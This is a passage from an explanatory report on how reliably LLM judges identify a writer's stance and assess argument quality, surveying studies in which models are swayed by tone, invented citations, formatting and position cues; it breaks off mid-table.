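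Kaushal and colleagues rebuilt the dataset to remove this shortcut. They added the negation of each merger as a new target, which swaps the "support" and "refute" labels, and paired tweets with mergers they did not concern. The score of the classifier given only the tweet fell to 26, barely above random guessing at about 22. The score of the classifier given both the tweet and the target fell to 51, so it had relied partly on the same shortcut.

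The reverse error is to guess the author's position from the topic. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a case in which an LLM assumed a text supported environmental protection because most people regard that as right. A judge that made this mistake would read an argument for an unpopular position as a poor argument for the popular one.

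### Attempts to separate stance from tone

Models classify stance better when the prompt asks for stance. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 8B classify 2,390 tweets about politicians, which people had labelled for support or opposition. Each model classified every tweet three times, once for stance, once for emotional valence (how positive or negative the emotion is), and once for "sentiment", which the prompt didn't define.

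All three models matched people's stance labels best with the stance prompt and worst with the valence prompt. The models mostly took "sentiment" to mean valence, and Burnham estimates that a researcher who used the sentiment prompt to measure opinion would be correct at most about two-thirds of the time. A developer who wants a judge to identify a writer's position should therefore ask for the position explicitly.

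Telling a model to ignore tone is less reliable. In *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-70B on three datasets, divided into positive, neutral and negative texts. Within each group, they measured recall for each stance, which is the share of texts with that stance that the model labelled correctly. If a model found 90% of the opposing texts in the negative group but only 60% of the supporting texts and 60% of those neutral in stance, the standard deviation of the three recalls would be 14.1 points. Their bias score is the average of the three groups' standard deviations.

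On the SemEval tweets, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a bias score of 27.1 and Llama-2 had 17.8. Adding a warning that sentiment was a misleading cue raised the score in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. Four worked examples with step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the SemEval tweets to 18.1 and improved its F1 from 52.8 to 67.6, but they raised Llama-2's bias score to 27.5. The researchers conclude that prompting doesn't remove the bias, though in their results the effect varied with the prompt and the model.

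The bias score is also an imperfect measure of reliance on tone, because a model that rarely answered "neutral" would score high even if tone had no effect on its answers. Better evidence is that both models tended to label positive texts "support" and negative ones "against".

To reduce this bias, Li, Zhao and colleagues propose a second, much smaller model that reads the text together with the LLM's label and explanation, then corrects the label. Its training data include rewrites that change the words and sentiment but keep the stance, and others that reverse the stance, to teach the model to respond to stance rather than wording or sentiment. The researchers report that this reduced the bias and improved accuracy, including on new targets. However, the method requires labelled training data, which developers who use an LLM judge often want to avoid collecting.

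Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Stance*, instead made models work through six steps. The model describes the context, states the main idea, analyzes the emotional words and tone, compares the text with each possible stance, checks its reasoning, and only then gives a label. The method raised the average F1 of all four models on the SemEval tweets:

| Model | Without the steps | With the steps |
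|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.7 | 76.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 63.5 | 71.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0 | 76.2 |

The comparison removes all six steps at once, so the gain may have little to do with the analysis of tone. Models using the method still misread emotion, particularly in sarcasm and irony. The other kinds of error the researchers found were missed context, faulty reasoning and missing background knowledge.

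### Failures that persist in 2025 and 2026

Dialect and writing complexity can also mislead LLMs. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, used software to label existing posts for both. They found that LLMs wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana. They compared different posts rather than reworded versions of the same post, so other differences between the posts may explain part of this.

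Implicit positions remain difficult for models to detect. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, all old models when the paper appeared in June. The paper rated each text on seven sources of difficulty, such as whether the text names its target and whether understanding it takes background knowledge. Among texts that take a side, accuracy fell from 75.5% in the easiest group to 60.5% in the middle group and 32.3% in the hardest.

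The type of error also changed with difficulty. The models overused "against" on easier texts and "none" on the hardest. In the hardest SemEval group, 68 of the 87 opposing tweets were labeled "none". GPT-4o was much more accurate than GPT-4o-mini on texts of intermediate difficulty, but it answered "none" even more often on harder ones. On the 187 hardest SemEval tweets, accuracy was 58.3% with a plain prompt, 57.8% with added material from Wikipedia, and 47.1% with either worked examples or a debate between several copies of the model. GPT-4o-mini produced the difficulty ratings. Two other models largely agreed with its ratings on a sample, but no human checked them.

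The best systems in *StanceEval 2026* had the opposite problem of assigning a side to text that took none. The leading entry on tweets about women driving combined six LLMs, including GPT-5.6 and Claude models, and scored 89.9 on the "favor" and "against" labels. Its score fell to 66.5 when "none" was included, though this lower score is imprecise because only about 34 of the 352 tweets had that label. Albalawi and colleagues report that systems often assigned a side to news headlines and factual reports. The competition's ranking ignored the "none" label, which encouraged teams to make their systems guess a side.

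*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of newer models. In September 2026, the researchers tested four LLMs and Jev, a model built to choose from fixed options. They used VAST, which has 3,006 English examples, and a set of 2,584 Chinese conversations in which the model had to label the stance of the last message. The F1 scores here are averages across all three labels.

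| Model | F1, English texts | F1, Chinese conversations | "Favor" and "against" swapped | Errors involving "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 35 | 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 101 | 609 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 373 | 702 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 275 | 803 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 462 | 711 |

*The last two columns count errors on the Chinese conversations.*

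GPT-5.6 reversed the position in only 1.4% of the conversations. If it judged the resident's letter about the congestion charge, it would be more likely to find no position, and mark the letter down for lacking a claim, than to mistake support for opposition. Qwen3.8-Flash reversed the position in 18% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 11%, so reversals are still a practical concern for developers who choose cheap models as judges.

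These figures may understate what the LLMs can do, because the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning and gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 texts in one request. Some of the errors may also reflect the datasets' conventions about what counts as neutral. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 79.9 on the English texts after training on that dataset's labels, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 without such training.

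All five models did worse on the Chinese conversations when the target was a full claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored 70.7 on claims and 78.0 on noun phrases. Li, Ning and colleagues suggest that claims are harder because they can contain negations and conditions. Judges of essays and debates often face such claims. For example, "the city should charge drivers unless they have no other way to get to work" is a harder target than "the congestion charge".

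## Agreement with people on argument quality

After identifying a writer's position, a judge still has to assess the reasons for it. Researchers usually test this by having people rate a set of arguments and measuring how closely a model's scores match theirs. But a model can match people's answers without following the arguments. Argument mining, the field that trains programs to find claims and reasons in text, produced a clear example of this before LLM judges existed.

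### A warning from argument mining

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, released in 2018, a model reads a claim and a reason and chooses between two warrants that might connect them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google, which would support the opposite claim.

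In its best run, BERT chose the correct warrant, the assumption linking a reason to a claim, on 77% of the test items, only three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious of this result because the task requires background knowledge that BERT had not been given. They trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claims or reasons, and its best run still scored 71%, because the wording of the warrants was enough to predict many of the answers. In 64% of the items across the dataset, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was correct in 61% of those items. Other common words, such as "is" and "do", were weaker clues.

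To remove these clues, Niven and Kao added a copy of each item with the claim negated. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is then correct once and wrong once, so a model can't pick the answer from the warrant's wording alone. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as guessing.

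*Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (2025) found a similar problem on a larger scale. It reviewed 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024, then tested BERT and three similar models (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP) on 17 of them. All four did well on the usual benchmarks but poorly on other datasets, which the paper attributes partly to shortcuts. The datasets also define "argument" differently, so a model that applied one definition perfectly would still make mistakes on data labelled with another.

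An LLM judge usually isn't trained on a benchmark's labels, so it is less likely to learn such clues. But its agreement with human ratings still doesn't show how it reached its scores.

### Ratings of single arguments

In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) compared ratings from GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, both now old models, with ratings from three experts and a group of students. The ratings covered 304 short arguments from online debates. Raters scored each argument as low, medium or high on fifteen qualities, from the acceptability of its premises to its emotional appeal.

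The human raters often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students. The experts agreed least, with an α of 0.17, on whether the language suited the issue and whether the argument answered enough counterarguments. Repeated runs of the same model agreed much more closely, with an overall α between 0.73 and 0.99, but this shows only that the models' scores were repeatable.

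To compare the models with people, the researchers kept only the arguments that all three experts, or all three students, had scored the same, which excluded the hardest cases. For the experts, this left between 53 and 136 arguments, depending on the quality being scored. PaLM 2's agreement with people was at most 0.71. Among the detailed qualities, the models agreed most with people on three parts of rhetorical quality (credibility, emotional appeal and appropriate language) and on whether the argument helps to settle the issue. GPT-3.5 did worst on two of the qualities closest to substance. It disagreed with the experts more than chance would produce on whether the premises were enough to support the conclusion and on counterarguments.

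Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using LLMs as additional annotators, because adding five sets of PaLM 2 ratings to the experts' ratings raised α from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding only one set lowered α to 0.37. PaLM 2's runs were nearly identical, so adding several raises the average agreement even if none agrees better with the experts.

Newer and larger models do better, but not by much. In a May 2026 paper, Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 104 billion parameters. The models compared pairs drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, and the researchers checked the models' answers against 13,952 human comparisons. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama with three worked examples in its prompt, matched people on 53.0% of pairs for logical and dialectical quality and 52.8% for rhetorical quality. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched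 on 46% to 48% of pairs, and choosing randomly among "A", "B" and "Tie" on about 36%.

The paper describes the agreement as moderate because the model's Cohen's κ was 0.493. But random answers, which should get a κ of about 0, got 0.286 by the same calculation, so the percentages are easier to interpret. Only one person compared each pair, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed. If people disagree as much here as Mirzakhmedova's experts did, 53% may be close to the best any judge could do.

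The nearly equal figures may mean that the model assesses the three qualities separately and does each about equally well. Or it may form one overall impression and base all three verdicts on it, as may have happened with the judges that Feuer and colleagues tested. Comparing the model's logical verdicts with people's rhetorical ones would help to show which is happening. If these matched about as well as the model's logical verdicts match people's logical ones, the model would probably not be separating the two qualities.

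### Why good writing can produce a good match

Suppose people read ten letters about the congestion charge and mark each one "good" or "bad" by its reasoning alone. Writers who reason carefully also tend to write carefully, so in most of the letters the quality of the reasoning and the writing go together. One judge ignores the reasoning and marks every polished letter "good":

| Letters | Reasoning | Writing | People's mark | Mark from a judge that sees only the writing |
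|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sound | Polished | Good | Good |
| 4 | Faulty | Clumsy | Bad | Bad |
| 1 | Sound | Clumsy | Good | Bad |
| 1 | Faulty | Polished | Bad | Good |

This judge matches people on eight letters out of ten, and its marks have a correlation of 0.6 with theirs. A second judge marks the reasoning but makes two mistakes, marking one of the sound, polished letters "bad" and one of the faulty, clumsy letters "good". It also matches people on eight letters with a correlation of 0.6, the same result as the first judge, which marks only the writing. The difference between the judges shows only in the last two letters, where either the reasoning or the writing is good but not both. Without those two letters, the first judge would match people perfectly.

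The rankings from Ocampo's best model correlated at about 0.48 with people's, so a judge could in principle do as well by attending only to style. *Winning on the Merits* (2017) found that debaters' style in real debates varied with the inherent strength of their material, and used this to predict that strength even in debates on new issues. Collecting more ratings of ordinary arguments would therefore give a more precise correlation, but wouldn't show whether a judge was responding to style or substance.

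### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 LLM judges on 631 speeches from a collection that IBM built to evaluate Project Debater, a computer system that debated people. The collection partly separates fluency from argument. The judges included GPT-4.1, OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and models from the Llama and Qwen families. The speeches average about 600 words, and 15 people rated each one from 1 to 5 for how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. The judges got almost the same instructions.

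The researchers measured agreement in two ways, and the results sometimes conflicted. Kendall's τ compares only the order of the speeches, while weighted κ compares the scores themselves and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Suppose a person and two judges score three speeches:

| | Speech 1 | Speech 2 | Speech 3 | τ with the person | Weighted κ with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
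| Person | 3 | 4 | 5 | | |
| Strict judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Generous judge | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

*The κ values use penalties in proportion to the difference in scores.*

The strict judge ranks the speeches in the same order as the person but scores each one two points lower. The generous judge reverses the order of the first two speeches but uses the same range of scores as the person, so its κ is higher.

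This pattern appeared in the real data, where Llama-3.1-8B had a higher κ but a lower τ than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. The stronger judges generally ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. Only the order matters when choosing the better of two speeches, but a teacher who used such a judge with a fixed pass mark would fail students whom most human graders would pass. The κ values are also less certain than the τ values, because the researchers calculated κ from pairs of annotators who had as few as 50 speeches in common and τ from the average human score for every speech.

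Human experts gave 152 of the speeches, and automatic methods produced the rest. GPT-2, an early language model, wrote some of these. According to Sternlicht and colleagues, its speeches may flow better but have weaker arguments. Another program joined human-written arguments into speeches, which may be stronger in content but harder to follow. A judge that mostly rewarded fluency should overrate the GPT-2 speeches.

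Qwen2.5-72B gave the GPT-2 speeches an average of about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did, but agreed with people in giving the experts' speeches about 4. It also scored the joined human arguments lower than people did, but by a smaller margin. Other strong judges scored similarly, and the average scores of five of them correlated with people's at 0.85 to 0.92 across the eight sources of speeches. This is evidence against the idea that capable judges are more easily impressed by fluent wording than people are, but it is not conclusive, because nobody rated flow and argument separately. A judge could also mark down a GPT-2 speech for drifting off topic without assessing any of its reasons.

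Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and five strong judges all scored them higher on average than the human experts' speeches. Two of the judges, o3-mini and a smaller version of GPT-4.1, are OpenAI models, like GPT-4.1 itself, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open Llama and Qwen judges also gave the new speeches higher average scores. The GPT-4.1 speeches had clear paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary, while the experts' were transcripts of recorded talks. The researchers acknowledge that this difference in style may have affected the scores. No people rated the new speeches, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4.1's arguments were better than the experts' or only more neatly written.

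### Debate winners

In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could pick the winners of written debates from debate.org, where readers voted on who had made the more convincing arguments. They kept debates of three to five rounds in which one side had won by more than two votes. GPT-4 picked the audience's winner in up to 86% of 1,500 debates, and GPT-3.5 in up to 82%. On a set of 75 of these debates, two of the researchers picked the audience's winner 77% and 79% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4 and 80% for GPT-3.5.

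Much cruder methods also score well. Always picking the side that spoke last would have been right in about 68% of debates. Llama 2 70B scored 66%, so its score alone doesn't show whether its verdicts depended at all on what the debaters said.

The accuracy of the two better models also depended on what the prompt called the two sides, which has nothing to do with how well they argued:

| Names for the supporting and opposing sides | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
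|---|---|---|
| A and B | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| P and C | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| 1 and −1 | 72.1% | 86.2% |
| Pro and Con | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| A and B, when asked for the loser | 37.7% | 80.9% |

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as debate judges on a balanced set of 1,300 debates, in which each side won half the time and the last speaker also won half the time. When they swapped the labels 1 and −1 between the two sides, GPT-3.5 changed its choice of winner in 589 debates, and in 556 of these it chose the side labeled −1 both times. GPT-4 changed its choice in 177 debates and chose the side labeled −1 both times in 166 of them. Both models also favored whichever side the question listed second.

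The bias toward −1 may have helped GPT-4 get its best score, because −1 was the label for the opposing side, which won about 60% of the 1,500 debates.

Both models also favored the last speaker. With the names A and B, GPT-3.5 chose the last speaker in 64% of the balanced debates and GPT-4 in 55%, when the correct share was 50%. A final speech can answer everything that came before it, so giving it some extra weight isn't always a mistake, but the models gave it more weight than the voters did. After the researchers shuffled both the names and the listing order, GPT-3.5 still leaned toward the supporting side and GPT-4 toward the opposing side.

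### Replies that changed someone's mind

On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, the person who wrote a post marks the replies that changed their view, so each mark records one person's reaction rather than an audience's combined votes. In August 2026, Chen, Chen and Li reported in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* how well eight models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7, could tell successful replies from unsuccessful ones. They used 3,016 pairs, each containing one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Each model saw one reply at a time and, playing the author of the post, decided whether the reply had changed its view.

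GPT-5.5 was the best at predicting whether a reply changed the author's mind, but it was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 54%. Cohen's κ was 0.178 for GPT-5.5 and 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini. No human readers tried the task, so it isn't clear how much better a person could do without knowing the author. The labels also contain errors, since a reply counts as a failure if it changed the author's mind only after further discussion.

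Chen and colleagues estimated odds ratios for several features of the replies to compare how each feature related to success with people and with models. A ratio above 1 means that replies with more of the feature were more likely to succeed, with the other features held constant.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
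| Words that do not appear in the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Lists or bullet points | 1.06* | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |

*\*Not statistically significant.*

Length was the strongest cue for both people and models. They differed most clearly in that people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. People also responded slightly to confident wording, but the models did not. The estimates for lists and bullet points are almost the same for people and models, although the paper's summary describes the models as favoring formatting. The models' estimate is statistically significant partly because it pools eight models' judgments and so rests on much more data. These are all correlations, so they don't show that any feature caused the result.

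Replies that appealed only to emotion persuaded 42% of the authors but just 24% of the models on average. This suggests that emotional tone influenced the models less than it influenced people. However, only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind.

The role assigned in the prompt strongly affected the type of error. All eight models accepted fewer replies when they predicted the author's reaction as outside observers than when they played the author. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, playing the author, wrongly accepted replies in 37.6% of all cases and wrongly rejected them in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted 8.6% and wrongly rejected 38.2%, so its overall accuracy hardly changed.

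Low agreement on this task doesn't show that the models judged the reasoning badly. An author can reject a sound argument out of stubbornness or accept a weak one that touches on a personal experience. A judge meant to score soundness would be wrong to agree with the author in such cases.

### The limits of human ratings

People's own beliefs affect which arguments they rate highly. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, studied votes on debate.org, which Liu and colleagues later used. They selected debates between a liberal and a conservative and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points. In debates about politics, whether the voter shared a debater's ideology was enough to predict 80.4% of the votes. Features of the text, such as politeness, rhetorical questions and signs of evidence, predicted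 59.6%, and using both predicted 81.8%.

The gap between 80.4% and 59.6% is weaker evidence against the voters than it looks, because the text features don't measure how good the reasoning was. But no analysis of the text alone could have predicted more than 75.4% of these votes, because voters who read the same debate often chose different winners, and a prediction based only on the text must be the same for all of them. The points also included marks for conduct, sources and spelling, although convincing arguments counted most.

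Shared beliefs had less influence in another test, which covered debates about religion between an atheist and a Christian and included only voters who had changed their minds. Shared religion and features of the wording each predicted 65.4% of the outcomes in that test. Reactions may also depend on a reader's personality. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) measured people's personalities and prior beliefs, then tested whether factual or emotional exchanges changed their views.

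If raters' beliefs influence their ratings, a judge can match those ratings better by sharing the beliefs. In the ten-letter example, suppose people were swayed by polish and reversed their marks on the two mixed letters. The judge that scored only the writing would then agree with them on all ten letters, while a judge that assessed the reasoning perfectly would agree on eight.

This leaves two explanations for why GPT-4 agreed with the debate.org audience more than the two researchers did. GPT-4 may have assessed the arguments better, or it may have been better at predicting what that audience would like. Votes that people cast for debaters from the opposite political camp would help distinguish the two explanations, because shared ideology can't explain those votes.

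## Experiments that change tone, wording or named source and keep the argument

Sound reasoning and good writing usually occur together, so experimenters edit answers to separate them. In most of these experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, then chooses again after the experimenter rewrites one of them, for instance in an angry tone. If only the tone has changed, a judge that scores the argument should choose the same answer both times.

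The main threat to this design is that the rewrite may change more than the tone. The angry version of the congestion-charge argument changes little else. In most experiments, though, a language model rewrites the whole text. If it drops a qualification or makes a step harder to follow, the judge may be right to change its verdict.

The result also depends on which answer the experimenter adds the cue to. If a judge scores angry answers lower, making the better answer angry may switch the verdict to the worse one. But making the worse answer angry only lowers the score of an answer the judge already rejected, so the verdict stays the same and the judge appears unaffected by tone.

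### Emotional tone and citations in CALM

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested judges for twelve biases using CALM, their method for automating paired edits. To test tone, they had GPT-4-Turbo write two correct answers to each of a set of mathematics and science questions, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. To test authority, they added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to answers from preference datasets.

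The researchers measured how often each judge kept its verdict after an edit, and how often it gave the same verdict when given the same unedited prompt twice. The second figure matters because some verdicts change by chance.

| Judge | Same verdict on repeat, science and maths | After emotional rewrite | Same verdict on repeat, preference data | After invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.8% | 80.4% | 90.6% | 66.2% |
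| GPT-4-Turbo | 99.0% | 65.3% | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 69.9% | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 97.0% | 67.9% | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.9% | 66.0% | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 99.4% | 65.1% | 90.4% | 77.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15.4% of its verdicts when a citation was added and 14.4% when it judged the same answers again unchanged, so citations had almost no measurable effect on it. Emotional rewrites changed 19 to 34 more verdicts per hundred than repeating the judgment did. Emotion mostly counted against an answer, since judges became less accurate when the better answer was emotional and usually more accurate when the worse one was.

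### The same tests on judges from 2026

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reran nine of CALM's tests on seven LLM judges, five of them released in 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, including Jev. These models give a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. The researchers showed the better answer first in half of the pairs, whereas it always comes first in CALM's released data.

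They measured the effect of a cue by its excess, which is the share of verdicts that change after the edit minus the share that change on a plain repeat. Suppose a cue would by itself change 20 verdicts in 100, and chance changes 10 in 100. If the two act independently, chance turns 2 of the 20 back and changes 8 of the other 80. The experimenter sees 26 changes, and the excess is 16. In general,

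$$E = q(1-2r)$$

where q is the share of verdicts the cue changes and r is the share that chance changes. The excess can therefore understate the effect of a cue, but it doesn't overstate it.

The tone test used 150 of CALM's questions. Each percentage below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the clearer answer.

| Judge | Before the edit | Emotion in the clearer answer | Emotion in the less clear answer |
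|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 71% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 38% | 99% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 42% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98% | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 27% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 30% | 99% |
| Typed decision models (median) | 99% | 42% | 100% |

Newer judges were no more resistant to emotional tone. When the clearer answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, accuracy fell least for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, and most for GPT-6.1 Sol.

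These falls are less alarming than they look, because both answers in every pair are correct. The judges chose a calm, less clear explanation over an emotional one that had been clearer before the rewrite. They were also instructed to pick the better answer overall, and the prompt listed helpfulness first among six criteria and did not mention soundness. One angry rewrite, about the price of two cars, includes the line "Do I have to spell it out for you?", which a reader could reasonably find less helpful.

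The less clear answers often have an odd tone too. One explains the price of a pen in slang and calls the reader "dude", while another describes a longer walk as "an elongated duration of ambulation". The judges may therefore have originally preferred the clearer answer partly for its tone. After the rewrite, both answers had distracting wording, and it isn't obvious which a careful reader would choose.

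The judges tended to change their verdicts on the same rewrites, which gives some reason to suspect that the rewrites changed more than tone. When one of the 2026 LLM judges changed its verdict on an emotional rewrite, a second judge also changed its verdict 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge kept its verdict. The judges may share a dislike of the same phrases, or GPT-4-Turbo may have made some answers worse when rewriting them. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people assess the rewrites, and they acknowledge that an emotional rewrite can also affect clarity.

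But tone probably explains part of the effect. When the clearer answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the typical 2026 LLM judge changed 44% of its verdicts if the tone was cheerful, about 75% if it was sad or fearful, and 80% if it was angry. The same model made all the rewrites with the same instructions, so if careless rewriting were the only cause, the cheerful rewrites should have changed about as many verdicts as the others, unless cheerfulness is easier to add without losing clarity.

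Developers can't rely on a judge's confidence to catch these cases. In most of the tests, the typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given a probability below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could therefore send uncertain verdicts to a second judge, but emotion or a citation in the better answer also changed many of the confident ones.

### Citations, model names and claimed majorities

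Lukassen and colleagues found that most citations in CALM's released data belonged to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. They generated new ones and added them to each answer in turn. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with citations, while GPT-4o and all five 2026 LLM judges favored answers without them. Adding a citation to the better answer cut the 2026 judges' median accuracy (agreement with the preference label) from 67% to 31%, and adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. The judges were reacting to the citation in both cases, so the rise doesn't mean they assessed the answers better.

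Marking such citations down may still be sensible, because they were all invented and some were implausible. One credits Nelson Mandela with a remark about the last step in a bird's development. A judge that rated this answer lower might be reacting to the fabrication, which is a fault of substance under many criteria. Only a test with real citations could show whether these judges penalize references in general.

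Naming a reputable source had much less effect. In one test, the worse answer carried the name of a strong recent model, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer carried the name of an older one, such as GPT-3.5. For the five 2026 LLM judges, the excess was 1 to 6 verdicts per hundred. Every judge's prompt included an instruction not to favor certain names. The test used names of AI models, so the result may not apply to a named scientist, politician or newspaper.

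The 2026 LLM judges also mostly resisted a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote in one explanation that "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B each had an overall excess of 6 verdicts per hundred, but Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models built from Qwen3.8-27B, had excesses of 26 and 27. These two were trained differently from Qwen3.8-27B, received requests in a different form and gave no written explanation, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences made them more susceptible.

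### Cues placed on the worse answer

Emotional tone looks much less important in JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, March 2026). Zhou and colleagues tested eleven LLM judges and seven reward models on twelve cues. For style cues, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers in a pair, weakening or removing the cue in the better answer and adding it to the worse one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

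| Judge | Length | Attractive formatting | Confident wording | Citations | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 12.2% | 9.0% | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B), a reward model | 15.5% | 20.4% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% |

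JudgeBiasBench's results probably differ from the rerun of CALM mostly because it puts emotion only in the worse answer, where disliking emotion doesn't lead a judge to choose wrongly. Lukassen and colleagues also found almost no harm from emotion in the worse answer. JudgeBiasBench can therefore detect judges that reward emotion, and it found few that do so strongly, but it would miss the dislike of emotion found in the rerun.

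The benchmark's filter may also have lowered the figures. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair again, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where Gemini's choice matched the original human preference. This removed pairs where the rewrite had damaged the better answer, but also pairs where it had merely swayed Gemini. Since judges tend to change their verdicts on the same rewrites, many of the removed pairs might have swayed other judges too.

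Some of the remaining changes are probably noise, and the benchmark has no repeated-prompt baseline to subtract. Across all twelve cues, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong after the edits and 291 went from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became right, which is much clearer evidence that the model favored the cues.

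### An attempt to train the bias out

Zhou and colleagues also tried to train judges to resist these cues. They had GPT-4o write extra rejected answers with subtle errors and a prominent cue, such as confident wording. They trained the judge first on a small set of GPT-4o's written reasoning, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for picking the correct answer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the share of correct verdicts that became wrong fell from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the extra answers lowered it only to 20.7%, so those answers accounted for much of the gain.

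But this judge may have learned to penalize the cues. It was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the edited ones, whereas a judge that ignored the cues should have been about equally accurate on both. The extra training answers were always wrong, so the judge could learn to treat a cue as evidence that an answer is wrong. This helps on a benchmark that mostly puts the cues on the worse answer, but in ordinary use it could lead the judge to reject a correct answer for sounding confident.

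Two reward models trained with a similar method showed the same pattern. The one built from Llama 3.1 8B was right on 77.2% of the original pairs and 83.7% of the edited ones. On JudgeBench, however, the trained Qwen judge did slightly worse, scoring 49.7%, compared with 53.4% after the same training without the extra answers. Adding cues to the better answers would test whether the new judges ignore style or now penalize it.

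### Formatting and five judges

Many recent judges seem to prefer formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, with features such as headings, bullet points and bold type. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one, so an impartial judge would score 0.

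| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
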